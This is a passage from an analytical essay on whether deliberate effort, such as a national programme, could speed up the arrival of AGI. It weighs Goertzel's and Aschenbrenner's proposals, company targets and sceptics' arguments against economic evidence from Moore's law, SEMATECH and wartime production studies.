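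Goertzel's ten-year estimate is compatible with Kurzweil's date of 2045. Goertzel accepted 2045 as a reasonable guess at the most likely date, given how people and funders behave. Ten years was his guess at how quickly they could get there with a concerted and well-funded effort. He made that estimate in 2006, so he was claiming that such an effort could bring the singularity forward by 29 years, to 2016.

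People often asked Goertzel whether AGI would take a Manhattan Project. In October 2010 he replied with a plan for 33 people to build an "AGI toddler", which researchers could teach, study and build on. Ten people would program the AI, five would work on infrastructure, five on robotics and five on a virtual world, and the rest would handle support and management. At about $130,000 a year each, plus computers and an office, the project would cost $5 million a year, or $25 million over five years. Moving it to Brazil or China would roughly halve the cost. Goertzel expected the work to take five years, but said it might take three, or as many as eight.

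He believed he already had a design, so he wasn't asking for money to look for one. He had been refining it, under the name CogPrime, since about 1996, and estimated that his colleagues had implemented perhaps 40% of it. He conceded that several research problems, each worthy of a doctoral thesis, still had to be solved.

Goertzel's $25 million budget for CogPrime is hard to believe. Between 1998 and 2001, his company Webmind had a 45-person AGI research team, larger than the one he asked for in 2010, and he reports learning from it only what a prototype would teach, including some things not to do. Large language models, which take a different approach, later came much closer to human abilities, and the companies that build them spend billions of dollars a year. It seems much more likely that $25 million was a serious underestimate than that every investor missed an extraordinary bargain.

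Goertzel attributes investors' reluctance partly to forecasts. An investor who asked a professor at the local university would probably hear that human-level AI was centuries away. One who opened Kurzweil's book would find the date 2029 and start worrying about it around 2025. Neither had a reason to invest in 2010. Someone who trusts steady progress to produce human-level AI has less reason to fund a deliberate push, even if the push would work.

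To break the deadlock, Goertzel hoped for an "AGI Sputnik", a demonstration that would make people take AGI as seriously as the Soviet satellite had made them take space flight. But he needed money to build it. Good had noticed the same problem in 1965, writing that even a millikeynes might be difficult to raise without building the machine first. In 2022, ChatGPT probably became the demonstration Goertzel had hoped for, and most of the money it attracted went to more language models.

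Some readers of the 2010 post were glad that Goertzel lacked funds. One wrote that nobody had yet worked out how to make such a system safe, so a faster project would only bring the end of the world closer. Goertzel thought that theory alone would never solve the safety problem and that researchers would have to build systems and experiment with them. He also suspected that some other technology would ruin humanity first unless a beneficial "AGI Nanny" watched over it. This argument, which is close to Good's original one, is that we need an early AGI to survive. That is a separate claim from saying that AGI needs a special effort to arrive.

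People who shared Goertzel's goal also doubted that massive funding would make much difference. In *How Long Until Human-Level AI?* (2011), Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel surveyed 21 people who attended AGI-09, a 2009 research conference on AGI. Most expected human-level AI within a few decades, though they disagreed strongly about the timing and order of the milestones. They were especially doubtful about funding that went to only a few approaches, and most preferred many funded teams to a single large project.

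The sample is tiny, and people who go to an AGI conference are surely keener on AGI than most AI researchers. Their doubts about funding are more striking for that reason, since many of them might have received some of it. Their preference for many teams makes sense given how much they disagreed. A single large project has to choose one design or a few, and in 2009 nobody knew which design would work. Goertzel was asking people to fund a different approach from the one that has since gone furthest.

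Ten years from the 2006 talk was 2016, and ten years from the 2014 book was 2024, and both dates passed without a singularity. This doesn't strictly refute Goertzel, because he promised ten years only if people made a real effort, and in 2010 he was still complaining that his project had no proper funding. But the condition makes his claim very hard to test, because even though the AI industry has since spent far more than he ever asked for, he can always reply that it spent the money on the wrong designs.

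His recent predictions are much closer to the trend. At a summit in 2024, he said he expected human-level AI within three to eight years, according to Live Science's *AI singularity may come in 2027 with artificial 'super intelligence'*. In Electronic Specifier's *Nine predictions for AI in 2026, from the father of AGI*, he called AGI in 2026 "possible, not probable" and doubted that scaling up language models would achieve it. He told Shapira that the world is "basically on track" to Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI by 2029. Unlike Kurzweil, Goertzel thinks an AGI that can revise its own code and build new hardware for itself will reach a singularity well before 2045.

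A push therefore has much less to gain now than it did in 2010. The AGI toddler Goertzel then hoped to see by 2015 would have arrived fourteen years before 2029, Kurzweil's date for human-level AI, although a toddler is an easier target. At the end of 2026, a push aimed at AGI could beat Kurzweil's date by only two or three years.

Goertzel still wants AGI soon, and told Shapira that beneficial superintelligence may be the only way to stop our species from annihilating itself. But he doesn't want a national programme to build it. In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, he argues against both a slowdown and an American race to lead, because whatever the leader builds will spread to everyone else within months. He prefers open systems on networks with no central owner. His current design, Hyperon, uses learning methods he says can run on many ordinary computers instead of a few giant data centres.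 He doesn't yet claim that Hyperon will lead to AGI, but if it does, a government that invested in giant data centres will have spent its money on the wrong infrastructure.

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called on the leading AI companies to slow the improvement of their models. Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*, grants that the risks are real and that developers are not taking enough care, but thinks the worry is mixed with self-interest and elitism. He also plays down the idea that the right people must get AGI first, because everyone has both beneficial and evil tendencies. He had sounded surer in the comments on his 2010 post, writing that the "good guys" had an opportunity to get there first.

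### When the state takes over

In *Situational Awareness*, an essay series published in June 2024, Aschenbrenner estimated that training compute was growing about threefold a year and that better algorithms were contributing a similar factor. Together, they were raising effective compute roughly tenfold a year. Extending these trends, and allowing for improvements in how people use models, he thought AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible. He thought automated researchers might then make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less.

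That forecast does not require a government project. Aschenbrenner includes one because he thinks no startup could protect such systems from Chinese spies and finds it absurd that the US government would leave a decisive military technology to a private company. He imagines the leading labs joining a national effort, on terms perhaps closer to the Pentagon's dealings with Lockheed Martin than to outright nationalization. A few hundred of the best researchers would move to a secure site. The project's main purpose is control, though he also cares about speed because he wants the United States to stay far enough ahead of China to have time for safety work.

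If events went as he expected, a government that took over the labs a year before an intelligence explosion would look as though it had caused the explosion, even if the labs would have produced one at nearly the same time without the takeover.

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress set up to study the security effects of trade with China, made a more direct case for racing. In its November 2024 annual report, it asked Congress to establish a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission proposed multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and wanted the Pentagon to give the project's supplies its highest priority rating. Its argument is about speed, particularly relative to China, but the recommendation has no target date or budget, so it is unclear how many years the commission expected to gain. The commission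 can only advise Congress, which decides whether to fund the project.

When President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025, he also likened its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project, though for a different purpose. He told the Department of Energy to link the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data, use them to train AI models for science, and identify at least twenty challenges in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and semiconductors. The department aims to double the productivity of American research within a decade.

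In December 2025 the department announced a little over $320 million of investments for this work. The Apollo-scale programme that Epoch AI considered would spend more than 700 times as much every year. The Genesis Mission also has a different aim, which is to apply AI to science, and none of the goals in the order is to build AGI. It may help AI indirectly, for example through better chips, but that is far from what the commission asked for.

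China's published plans don't describe a crash programme for AGI either. In 2017 its State Council set the goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is mostly about using AI across the economy, with targets of more than 70% adoption of new AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. These documents are poor evidence that China is already in the race to AGI that the commission wanted America to win. They don't rule it out, because a government could pursue AGI and wide adoption at the same time, and a secret programme wouldn't appear in a public plan.

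### The companies' own targets

Companies have been more specific than governments about building AI that builds AI. In October 2025, Sam Altman announced that OpenAI aimed to have an automated AI research "intern" by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. He added that the company might totally fail to reach these goals.

The second target is much more ambitious than the first. An intern does work somebody else assigns and checks, while a true automated researcher would carry out whole projects. Axios reported in July 2026 that people still chose the research goals and checked the results, which is compatible with having interns but not with fully automated research. Only the 2028 target would come close to the machine Good had in mind.

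These are deliberate plans, but they belong to the baseline because OpenAI is pursuing them without a national programme. According to Goertzel's summary of its policy proposals, OpenAI mostly wants Washington to provide a durable federal framework and a stronger government safety institution, which could draw on classified intelligence and secure computing. The institution would assess frontier models but couldn't approve or block their release. OpenAI also wants the United States to keep its lead. These proposals support a race already under way and don't imply that AI would stall without the government.

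Anthropic starts from the same observation, that AI is already speeding up AI development while people do less and less of the work. By Goertzel's account, Anthropic wants to keep the option to slow down or pause. A credible pause would require several well-funded labs in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, with each able to check that the others had stopped. Anthropic compares this to arms control, but admits that such treaties took decades and that "we don't have that long". Goertzel objects that the comparison is weaker than it looks because AI, unlike nuclear weapons, makes countries richer.

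Amodei's September essay reversed the argument for a push by calling for slower progress. Goertzel writes that Altman and Elon Musk quickly endorsed the call, and Demis Hassabis did so more cautiously. The White House pushed back, and Beijing denounced the idea as fearmongering. Aschenbrenner had expected the state to direct the final sprint, but here company heads asked for a slowdown and both governments objected. Goertzel suspects that some of the executives have commercial motives. Even so, their request makes sense only if AI will keep advancing quickly unless someone deliberately slows it.

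## The case that neither route leads there soon

The sceptics expect AI to run into obstacles that nobody intended. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen thought the research would get too hard. The physicist Theodore Modis thinks exponential trends always flatten out. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think society will take decades to absorb it.

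### The complexity brake

In October 2011, Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves argued against Kurzweil's date of 2045 in an MIT Technology Review article. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* breaks their argument into steps. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. To get the software, researchers would have to understand the brain in detail, duplicate it, or build something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves didn't expect any of these to work by 2045.

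Their main reason was what they called the complexity brake. They argued, against Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, that each advance in brain science reveals more to explain. They wrote that understanding the brain's neural structure "is getting harder as we learn more", in a passage reprinted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011). Copying the brain wouldn't avoid the problem. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* quotes their comparison with birds, in which a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy isn't enough to simulate flight because the programmer also has to know how the parts work together.

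If they were right, faster computers would only run inadequate software faster, and a crash programme might pay for many brain scans that nobody could interpret. They accepted that a singularity might happen one day, but *Existential risk from AI* quotes them as expecting it to be "a very long time coming".

Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, answered Allen on complexity mainly by arguing that the brain's design has to fit in the genome, which compresses to about 50 million bytes. This limits how much design there is to understand, and it means that much of the brain's apparent complexity must come from learning and from repeated patterns. But even a short program can be very hard to understand, so we can't infer from the genome's size how long it would take to understand the brain.

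Cannon (2011) had given a better reply a few days earlier in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, pointing out that people can model and simulate systems they don't understand. He had brain scans in mind, but large language models proved his point in another way. Their developers trained them from scratch on text, without a detailed theory of the brain or even of how the finished models work. The complexity brake may well still hold in neuroscience, but AI developers avoided it.

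The brake could still apply in a more general form. If each improvement in AI is harder to find than the last, an intelligence explosion could fizzle out. That depends on how AI research progresses, and the difficulty of brain science is weak evidence about it.

### Exponentials that turn into S-curves

Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, argues that natural growth never stays exponential. It follows a logistic curve, whose rate of growth depends both on how much has already grown and on how much room is left. For a quantity X with a ceiling M,

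dX/dt = aX(1 − X/M)

where a is a constant. While X is small, the term in brackets is close to 1 and the growth looks exponential. Growth is fastest halfway up and stops near the ceiling.

Modis uses this equation to estimate how much growth remains. An exponential that matches the start of the curve later runs above it by a factor of 1/(1 − p), where p is the fraction of the ceiling already reached. At 13% of the ceiling, when the level can still grow seven to eight times, the gap is about 15%, and Modis thinks nobody could then confuse the two. He places the "knee" of Kurzweil's curves, where growth starts to have serious effects on society, at between 7% and 13% of the ceiling. From there the level could grow by a factor of 14 at most, which he considers far too little for a singularity.

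Kurzweil argues that a new method takes over when an old one levels off. Modis replies that the S-curves of successive methods add up to a larger S-curve, which also flattens.

Modis is surely right that no physical quantity can grow forever, but his estimate of the ceiling is much less well supported. Until the curve bends, the data hardly constrain how high the ceiling is. He fitted one S-curve to world population since 1900, and it flattens out this century. He fitted another to population since the time of Christ and got a ceiling of 1.75 trillion people around the year 2700, give or take 75%. He argues that nothing matters much before it reaches a tenth of its final size, partly by analogy with tree seedlings, which rabbits can eat.

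His forecasts have also done badly. He expected the number of transistors on a processor to rise no more than about eightfold from its 2012 level. His last data point was an Intel chip with 3.1 billion transistors. Ten years later, Nvidia's H100 had 80 billion, though it is a different kind of chip. He also said the internet boom was over for the time being, with use outside the United States and the European Union levelling off at 33% of the population. About three quarters of the world's people are now online.

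In a later update, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis counted "cosmic" milestones in history. An exponential trend predicted new ones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, but he saw none. His S-curve puts the next around 2033, and he suggests it could be a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. The choice of milestones is largely subjective, however, and 2033 is only four years after Kurzweil's date for human-level AI.

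Others besides Modis have predicted too early that growth would level off. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (sigmoids are S-curves) collects examples, including official forecasts that kept predicting an end to the growth of solar power. In early 2026, a team from Wharton fitted curves to data from METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete, and predicted that progress would slow. The next model released beat their forecast.

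The same post suggests that people who know nothing about what drives a trend should expect it to last about as long again as it already has. If rapid AI progress began in 2019, the median forecast is another seven years, and the chance that it ends within two years is 1 − 7/(7 + 2), or 22%. The rule is crude, but anyone who predicts an earlier end ought to have a reason.

The post's example of a real plateau is the airspeed record, which rose through several generations of engines and then stopped at about 3,500 km/h. Engineers had reached the limit of one kind of engine, and nobody was willing to pay for the next. A deliberate push might have raised the record further, so even a real plateau doesn't show that effort is useless.

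### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't depend on AI progress slowing down. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" leaves room for enormous change. They later conceded in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world.

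"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes between inventing AI methods, developing products and adopting them. A large language model is a method, and an AI code editor is a product. Adoption begins when somebody decides to use the editor, and organizations may then need years to change how they work. New methods can arrive every few months without speeding up the later stages much.

Safety concerns slow adoption most where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. One newer tool, meant to warn hospitals of sepsis, missed two thirds of cases. Safety concerns can also slow learning. The program AlphaZero taught itself chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took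 over two decades to develop because they had to learn on real roads, where crashes can kill people.

Electricity is the usual precedent for slow adoption. The economic historian Paul David called the spread of factories built around electric power "a long-delayed and far from automatic business", a description Rinehart (2026) quoted in testimony to the US Senate.

Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument holds "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up". This is a problem for both the programme account and the trend account. A national project might reach a laboratory milestone two years early, but if hospitals and courts kept adopting AI at the old pace, the changes people expect from it wouldn't come any sooner.

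A government can still change institutions, since it writes many of their rules. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, discuss clinical trials, which could hold back new medicines even if AI discovered them very quickly. They see this as a reason to ask how testing could become faster. A government might therefore bring forward more of AI's benefits by reforming drug testing than by buying chips, but such a reform wouldn't look much like the Manhattan Project.

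That November 2026 essay is also the latest statement of their view. They still think human and organizational change will set the pace, but they expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they take recursive self-improvement seriously. They see a growing gap between AI's rapid progress on tasks whose results are easy to check and its progress on open-ended work. When they had AI agents write research papers about AI, expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" the results.

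In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) told a machine learning conference that the framework is correct "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern. That is a very large exception, because many of the framework's opponents expect just such an intelligence explosion. He also argued that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work, which could be true even if the exception applied.

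### Who has to adopt AI first

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are looking at the wrong adopters, because the most aggressive users determine how quickly AI spreads, not cautious institutions like hospitals and courts. The group cites surveys in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Many of these people did not wait for their institutions to approve.

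This shows that people can pick up AI quickly, but not that it has changed much of their work. Narayanan and Kapoor had already cited a study that found 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

The AI Futures Project has a much stronger point about the AI companies. They are lightly regulated, good at using AI, and quick to adopt their own latest models. If AI can take over AI research, a loop in which AI builds better AI can run inside a few companies before most hospitals have adopted the technology. The group expects such a loop to begin within two to ten years of its reply, and thinks the resulting systems could help remove the other bottlenecks.

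It also disputes the claimed limits on how fast AI can learn. A teenager learns to drive in a few months, so twenty years can't be the minimum. Today's AI needs far more examples than people do, but the group sees no reason why that must remain so. The group agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that automation will increase gradually rather than suddenly, but points out that exponential growth is gradual too.

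The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether AI research can speed up greatly without help from the slow parts of the economy, such as hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence about adoption is good, but most of it comes from outside the places where an intelligence explosion would start.

### Fast proofs and slow statistics

In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. Live Science reported that month that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) cites the result as an example of AI speeding up research.

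The same Federal Reserve economists found that most American firms were using AI lightly or not at all. AI's effect on productivity appeared small, and most of the recent rise in productivity growth began too early for generative AI to explain it.

Estimates of how many firms use AI vary with the survey. A quarter of US businesses use it, according to Census Bureau figures cited in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). In a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries, 69% of businesses reported using it, according to American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, call adoption among US firms "widespread but shallow", and found that executives perceived larger productivity gains than the researchers could measure.

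Jason Furman, a former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to compare the actual economy with one in which the data-centre boom never happened (Furman 2026, *The AI Boom's Two Engines*). He estimated that spending on data centres and their equipment, which had reached about $840 billion a year, had raised GDP by only about 0.3%, because companies import most of the equipment. Including the stock market boom brought the estimate to about 0.6%.

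These numbers cover the demand from building data centres and from richer shareholders. They leave out any gains from using AI, so they don't measure how useful it is. Furman thinks such gains are starting to appear, but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

Other economists are more optimistic. In March 2026, Imas wrote in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that revised national figures were starting to show gains from AI. Erik Brynjolfsson drew a similar conclusion when officials cut their count of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, because an economy that grows with fewer workers must be producing more per worker (Fortune, 2026). Researchers at the San Francisco Fed, quoted by Fortune (2026) in May, thought the country might be in the early stages of a boom that "will only become clear in retrospect", as in the mid-1990s.

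Slow growth in economic statistics fits what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but it is weak evidence against the AI Futures Project's forecast. The project expects the intelligence explosion to begin inside AI companies, so it might not show up in national output at all during its first year.

### Doubting a singularity without doubting AI

The past year's evidence has weakened doubts about AI's abilities much more than doubts about a singularity. The "complexity brake" that Allen and Greaves described didn't stop machines from doing original mathematics, although 2045, the date in their forecast, is still nineteen years away. Modis is right that growth has limits, but his dates and ceilings give little reason to expect AI to reach one soon. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that adoption lags far behind invention has held up best.

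Their evidence about open-ended research is also relevant but may soon be out of date. The Navier–Stokes solution came after the test in which reviewers rejected the agents' papers. It doesn't contradict that test's result, because a computer can check a proof but can't easily judge whether a research question was worth asking. AI research involves both kinds of work. An agent can test whether a new training method lowers the cost of a model, but its choice of which methods to pursue is harder to score.

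Forecasters, meanwhile, have been moving away from the sceptics. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that in November several prominent forecasters brought their predicted dates forward. He sees a substantial chance, though below 50%, that superintelligence able to fully automate AI research will arrive in 2027.

If he turned out to be right, Narayanan and Kapoor could still be right about hospitals. An intelligence explosion in Good's sense would have happened, and perhaps the unpredictable future Vinge described would have followed, while most of the economy was still working out how to use the previous generation of models.

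## Whether technological trends depend on deliberate effort

Kurzweil and Modis both argue from the shape of curves, but a curve can't show what would have happened if people had put in more or less effort. Moore's law is the best test case because the people who kept it going have explained how they did it, and economists have estimated what it cost.

### How chipmakers kept Moore's law going

In 1965 *Electronics* magazine asked Gordon Moore, who ran the research laboratory at Fairchild Semiconductor, to forecast the next ten years of the chip business. Integrated circuits were still so expensive that the military was their main buyer, and Moore wanted to persuade people that they would become the cheapest way to make electronics. In *Moore's Law at 40*, Moore (2006) writes that the law "is really about economics" and recalls his reasoning. A chip with few components wastes the manufacturing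 process, and a chip with too many usually comes out faulty, so at any time some number in between makes each component cheapest. The number of components on Fairchild's chips had been doubling every year, and Moore extended that trend for another decade, from about 60 to about 60,000.

Gordon Moore didn't expect his forecast of chip progress to be precise, but it held, and chipmakers began to treat it as a target. In *Gordon E. Moore*, a 1997 interview in Scientific American, he called it "a self-fulfilling prophecy". Companies knew they had to stay on the curve to compete, "so they put the effort in to make it happen". He thought this had helped Japanese firms most. Once they saw that memory chips quadrupled in capacity each generation, from one megabit to four, 16 and 64, they knew for the first time where the industry was heading.

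Moore compares chipmaking to selling real estate. Finished silicon has sold for roughly a billion dollars an acre for as long as he has been in the business, so a company that fits fewer transistors onto each acre pays more for each one, and its chips perform worse. But moving far ahead of other companies is also unprofitable, because the leader "has to bear the cost of the equipment by itself", as Moore said in a 2005 interview quoted in *Moore on Moore's Law* (Malik, 2023).

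Chipmakers buy most of that equipment from other firms, so Intel, which Moore co-founded, could keep pace with Moore's law only if its suppliers did too. The historian Christophe Lécuyer argues in *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020) that this is why Moore and his associates promoted the law so heavily and set up national and later international "roadmaps" for the industry. In his account, they used the law partly as a management tool.

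Physics still limits what a target can achieve. In 1975 Moore predicted that doubling every year would continue for about five more years before slowing to every two years. He was counting on a new kind of memory chip, but it lost data when stray radiation from its own packaging hit it, and the slowdown came at once. He also extended the trend in the size of silicon wafers, partly to show how ridiculous such exercises can be, and got a 57-inch wafer for 2000. Actual wafers reached about 12 inches.

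Moore's account also helps explain why the curve looks so smooth, which Jurvetson took as a sign that the economy didn't affect it. The chip industry's revenue slumped badly in the early 1980s, the mid-1980s and the early 1990s, but the number of transistors it produced kept climbing. A chip factory costs so much to build that owners prefer to keep it running in a slump and sell the chips for whatever they can get. In the year before the 1997 interview, the price of memory chips fell by 80%. The economy affected the industry's prices and profits, which charts of transistor counts don't show.

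### A consortium that changed the pace

In the late 1980s the US government made a deliberate attempt to strengthen American chipmaking, which had been losing ground to Japan. *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination* (Flamm, 2009) describes how the Defense Department agreed to pay half the cost of SEMATECH, a research consortium of American chipmakers with a budget of $200 million a year. The consortium's early work was unfocused, but in 1992 a new chief executive, William Spencer, gave it the clear goal of cutting the time between generations of manufacturing technology from three years to two.

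SEMATECH pursued this goal mainly through the roadmap. Chipmakers and their suppliers jointly identified which technologies the next generations of chips would need, when each had to be ready, and which unsolved problems could block progress. According to the National Academies' *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004), hundreds of scientists and engineers from companies, universities and government took part. The 1994 roadmap still assumed three-year generations, but the next generation arrived a year early, and the 1997 roadmap assumed two-year ones.

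Moving from three years to two is a large change, because the fifth new generation arrives after ten years instead of fifteen. If SEMATECH deserved all the credit, it would have been an exceptional bargain. The government's share was about $100 million a year, while Moore put the whole industry's research spending in 1997 at $20–30 billion.

It probably doesn't deserve all the credit. Flamm, who as a government official helped shape the policy of opening SEMATECH to foreign firms, says that stronger global competition also pushed companies to move faster. Moore attributes the change almost entirely to competition, saying that once everyone knew a new generation came every three years, companies tried to release theirs in two to get ahead. Price data can't settle the matter. Flamm reports that quality-adjusted memory prices fell by about 8% a year in the early 1990s and 48% a year in the late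 1990s, but part of the second figure must reflect the slump Moore described.

Either way, people deliberately sped up the trend and then found it hard to stop. Flamm notes repeated calls to slow the two-year cycle so that companies could earn more from each generation, but no firm dared to slow down in case its rivals didn't. Vinge expected competition to have the same effect on AI.

### Eighteen times the researchers

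Sustaining Moore's law also took increasing effort. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that doubling the density of computer chips every two years takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

These aren't literal heads. The working-paper version by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) explains the method. They added up research spending by 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers, then divided it by the average income of male American graduates. The result is the number of skilled people the money could have hired, which they call effective researchers. Research productivity is the growth rate of the technology divided by this number:

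research productivity = growth rate / effective researchers

Chip density that doubles every two years grows by about 35% a year. The effective number of researchers rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014 while that growth rate stayed the same, so research productivity fell 18-fold, or 6.8% a year. If productivity had stayed constant, 18 times as many researchers would have produced 18 times the growth rate, and chip density would now be doubling every six weeks.

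The size of the fall depends on whose research is counted. Bloom and colleagues get an 8-fold fall if they count only the share of each company's research that its patents suggest was about semiconductors, and a 26-fold fall with a broader measure. Counting Intel alone gives a fall of almost 350-fold, but Intel accounted for only 0.4% of the industry's research spending in 1971, so that number mostly reflects its growth from a start-up into a giant company. The calculation could also exaggerate the fall if it misses research by early companies that have since disappeared. Bloom and colleagues looked for those companies, and even an 8-fold fall would be large. Moore described the same trend in 1997, saying that work engineers used to do "relatively casually" now took teams of PhDs.

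The same pattern appears outside the chip industry. Bloom and colleagues found that the productivity of research on crop yields fell by about 5% a year. Across the American economy, research effort has grown 23-fold since the 1930s, or 4.3% a year, without speeding up productivity growth.

This is strong evidence that effort rose, but weaker evidence that the effort was necessary. The figures would look the same if chips had improved regardless of effort while companies wasted more and more money on research. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) leans towards a similar view. It cites a 2016 finding by Magee and colleagues that exponential improvement continues even when the number of patents isn't growing exponentially, and infers that the trend is independent of effort.

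Patents are a poor measure of effort, however. They are a product of research, and Bloom and colleagues cite earlier work showing that each dollar of research has been producing fewer patents. The number of patents could therefore stay flat while spending rose steeply. Dozens of competing companies also probably wouldn't keep spending billions on research that made no difference to their chips. Chips would surely stop improving if nobody worked on them, but what matters for a deliberate push is how much faster they would improve with more effort than usual, and a single upward trend can't show that.

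### Time or experience?

A related dispute concerns what drives costs down. One view generalizes Moore's law and treats cost as a function of time alone:

cost = B·e^(−mt)

Here B is the starting cost and m is the rate of decline. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) points out that this formula makes progress "inexorable", since it has no variable for anything people do.

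The other view comes from Theodore Wright, an aircraft engineer who proposed in 1936 that the cost of building an aeroplane falls as the manufacturer builds more of them. If x is the total number made so far, Wright's law is

cost = B·x^(−w)

where w measures how quickly costs fall with experience. In many industries, costs drop by about 20% each time x doubles. If this law is right, anyone who wants a technology to get cheaper sooner can simply make or buy more of it.

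Nagy and colleagues tested both laws, along with several others, on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. They fitted each law to the data up to some year, forecast later costs, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. Wright's law did best, but Moore's was close behind. A later comparison, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that Wright's law had only a slight advantage, and that when one law's forecast was badly wrong, the other's was usually wrong in the same direction.

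Moore's law and Wright's law are hard to tell apart because production of most technologies grows exponentially. If total output is x = e^(gt), then t = ln(x)/g, and putting this into Moore's formula gives cost = B·x^(−m/g), which is Wright's law with w = m/g. Suppose total output doubles every two years while costs fall by 20%. One analyst could attribute the fall to the passing of two years and another to the doubling of output, and nobody could tell from that industry's data which of them is right while these trends continue. The two analysts disagree only about what would happen if production suddenly doubled.

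When a product gets cheaper, people buy more of it, so falling costs can be a cause of rising production as well as a result of it. Even if costs fell with time alone, production experience would then appear to be responsible.

### What armoured cars can show

To separate the effects of time and experience, researchers need an industry whose production rose and fell sharply for reasons unrelated to cost. François Lafond, Diana Greenwald and Doyne Farmer found many such industries in the United States during the Second World War. The army's need for weapons rose suddenly because of events at the front and ended just as suddenly.

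*Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) describes an armoured car that Ford began producing in May 1943. Output reached 400 a month by September and dropped steeply by the following spring, but the hours of work needed for each car fell throughout. This fits learning from experience much better than economies of scale, under which the hours per car should have risen when output fell.

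They estimated how much of the decline in costs went with experience of making a product, and how much went with the passage of time, regardless of how much the factory had made. Time accounted for 33% of the decline in labour hours across 152 series covering aircraft, ships and vehicles, and experience accounted for the rest. Time accounted for 60% of the decline in the full cost of more than 500 military products, and 54% of the decline in army contract prices. They concluded that the two mattered about equally overall. *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), the published version, gives much the same conclusion in its abstract.

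The split is rough. Allowing each category of contract its own time trend made the effect of experience on contract prices disappear, although the margin of error was wide. The pattern also varied a great deal between products. An earlier study of a Boeing plant that made B-17 bombers found that productivity stopped improving when production slowed, the opposite of what happened with Ford's armoured car.

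The time share also doesn't measure how much progress would have happened without effort. Lafond and colleagues had no monthly data on research spending for each product, and federal research grew very fast during the war. Some of what they attribute to time was probably the work of government scientists, and some came from other industries where people were also trying hard. On the other hand, the factories mostly made large numbers of fixed designs. Getting better at building the same vehicle is a different task from inventing a new one, and AI developers do much more inventing.

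With those cautions, the study gives evidence that a push can work. Its results are hard to reconcile with the view that costs fall on a fixed timetable, or with the view that they depend only on how much people make. But the savings from experience depend on doubling total output. In the labour data, each doubling cut the hours needed by about 14%, so going from 1,000 to 2,000 vehicles saved as much, in percentage terms, as going from 2,000 to 4,000. A push that multiplies effort therefore tends to bring progress forward by a limited number of years, and a simple model shows how many.

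### A model of effort and progress

Let A be the level of a technology, such as the number of transistors on a chip, and let L be research effort. A standard model in growth economics makes the growth rate of A

g = θ·L^λ·A^(−β)

The constant θ sets the overall pace. The exponent λ measures how much progress increases with effort. It is 1 if doubling the number of researchers doubles progress, and less than 1 if they duplicate work or get in one another's way. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is above zero, the same effort produces slower growth as the technology advances.

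For g to stay constant, L^λ has to rise exactly as fast as A^β. If effort grows at rate n, this means λn = βg, or

g = λn/β

When ideas get harder to find, a steady exponential trend requires exponentially growing effort. The smooth line on Kurzweil's chart would then suggest that people kept increasing their effort rather than that they didn't need to.

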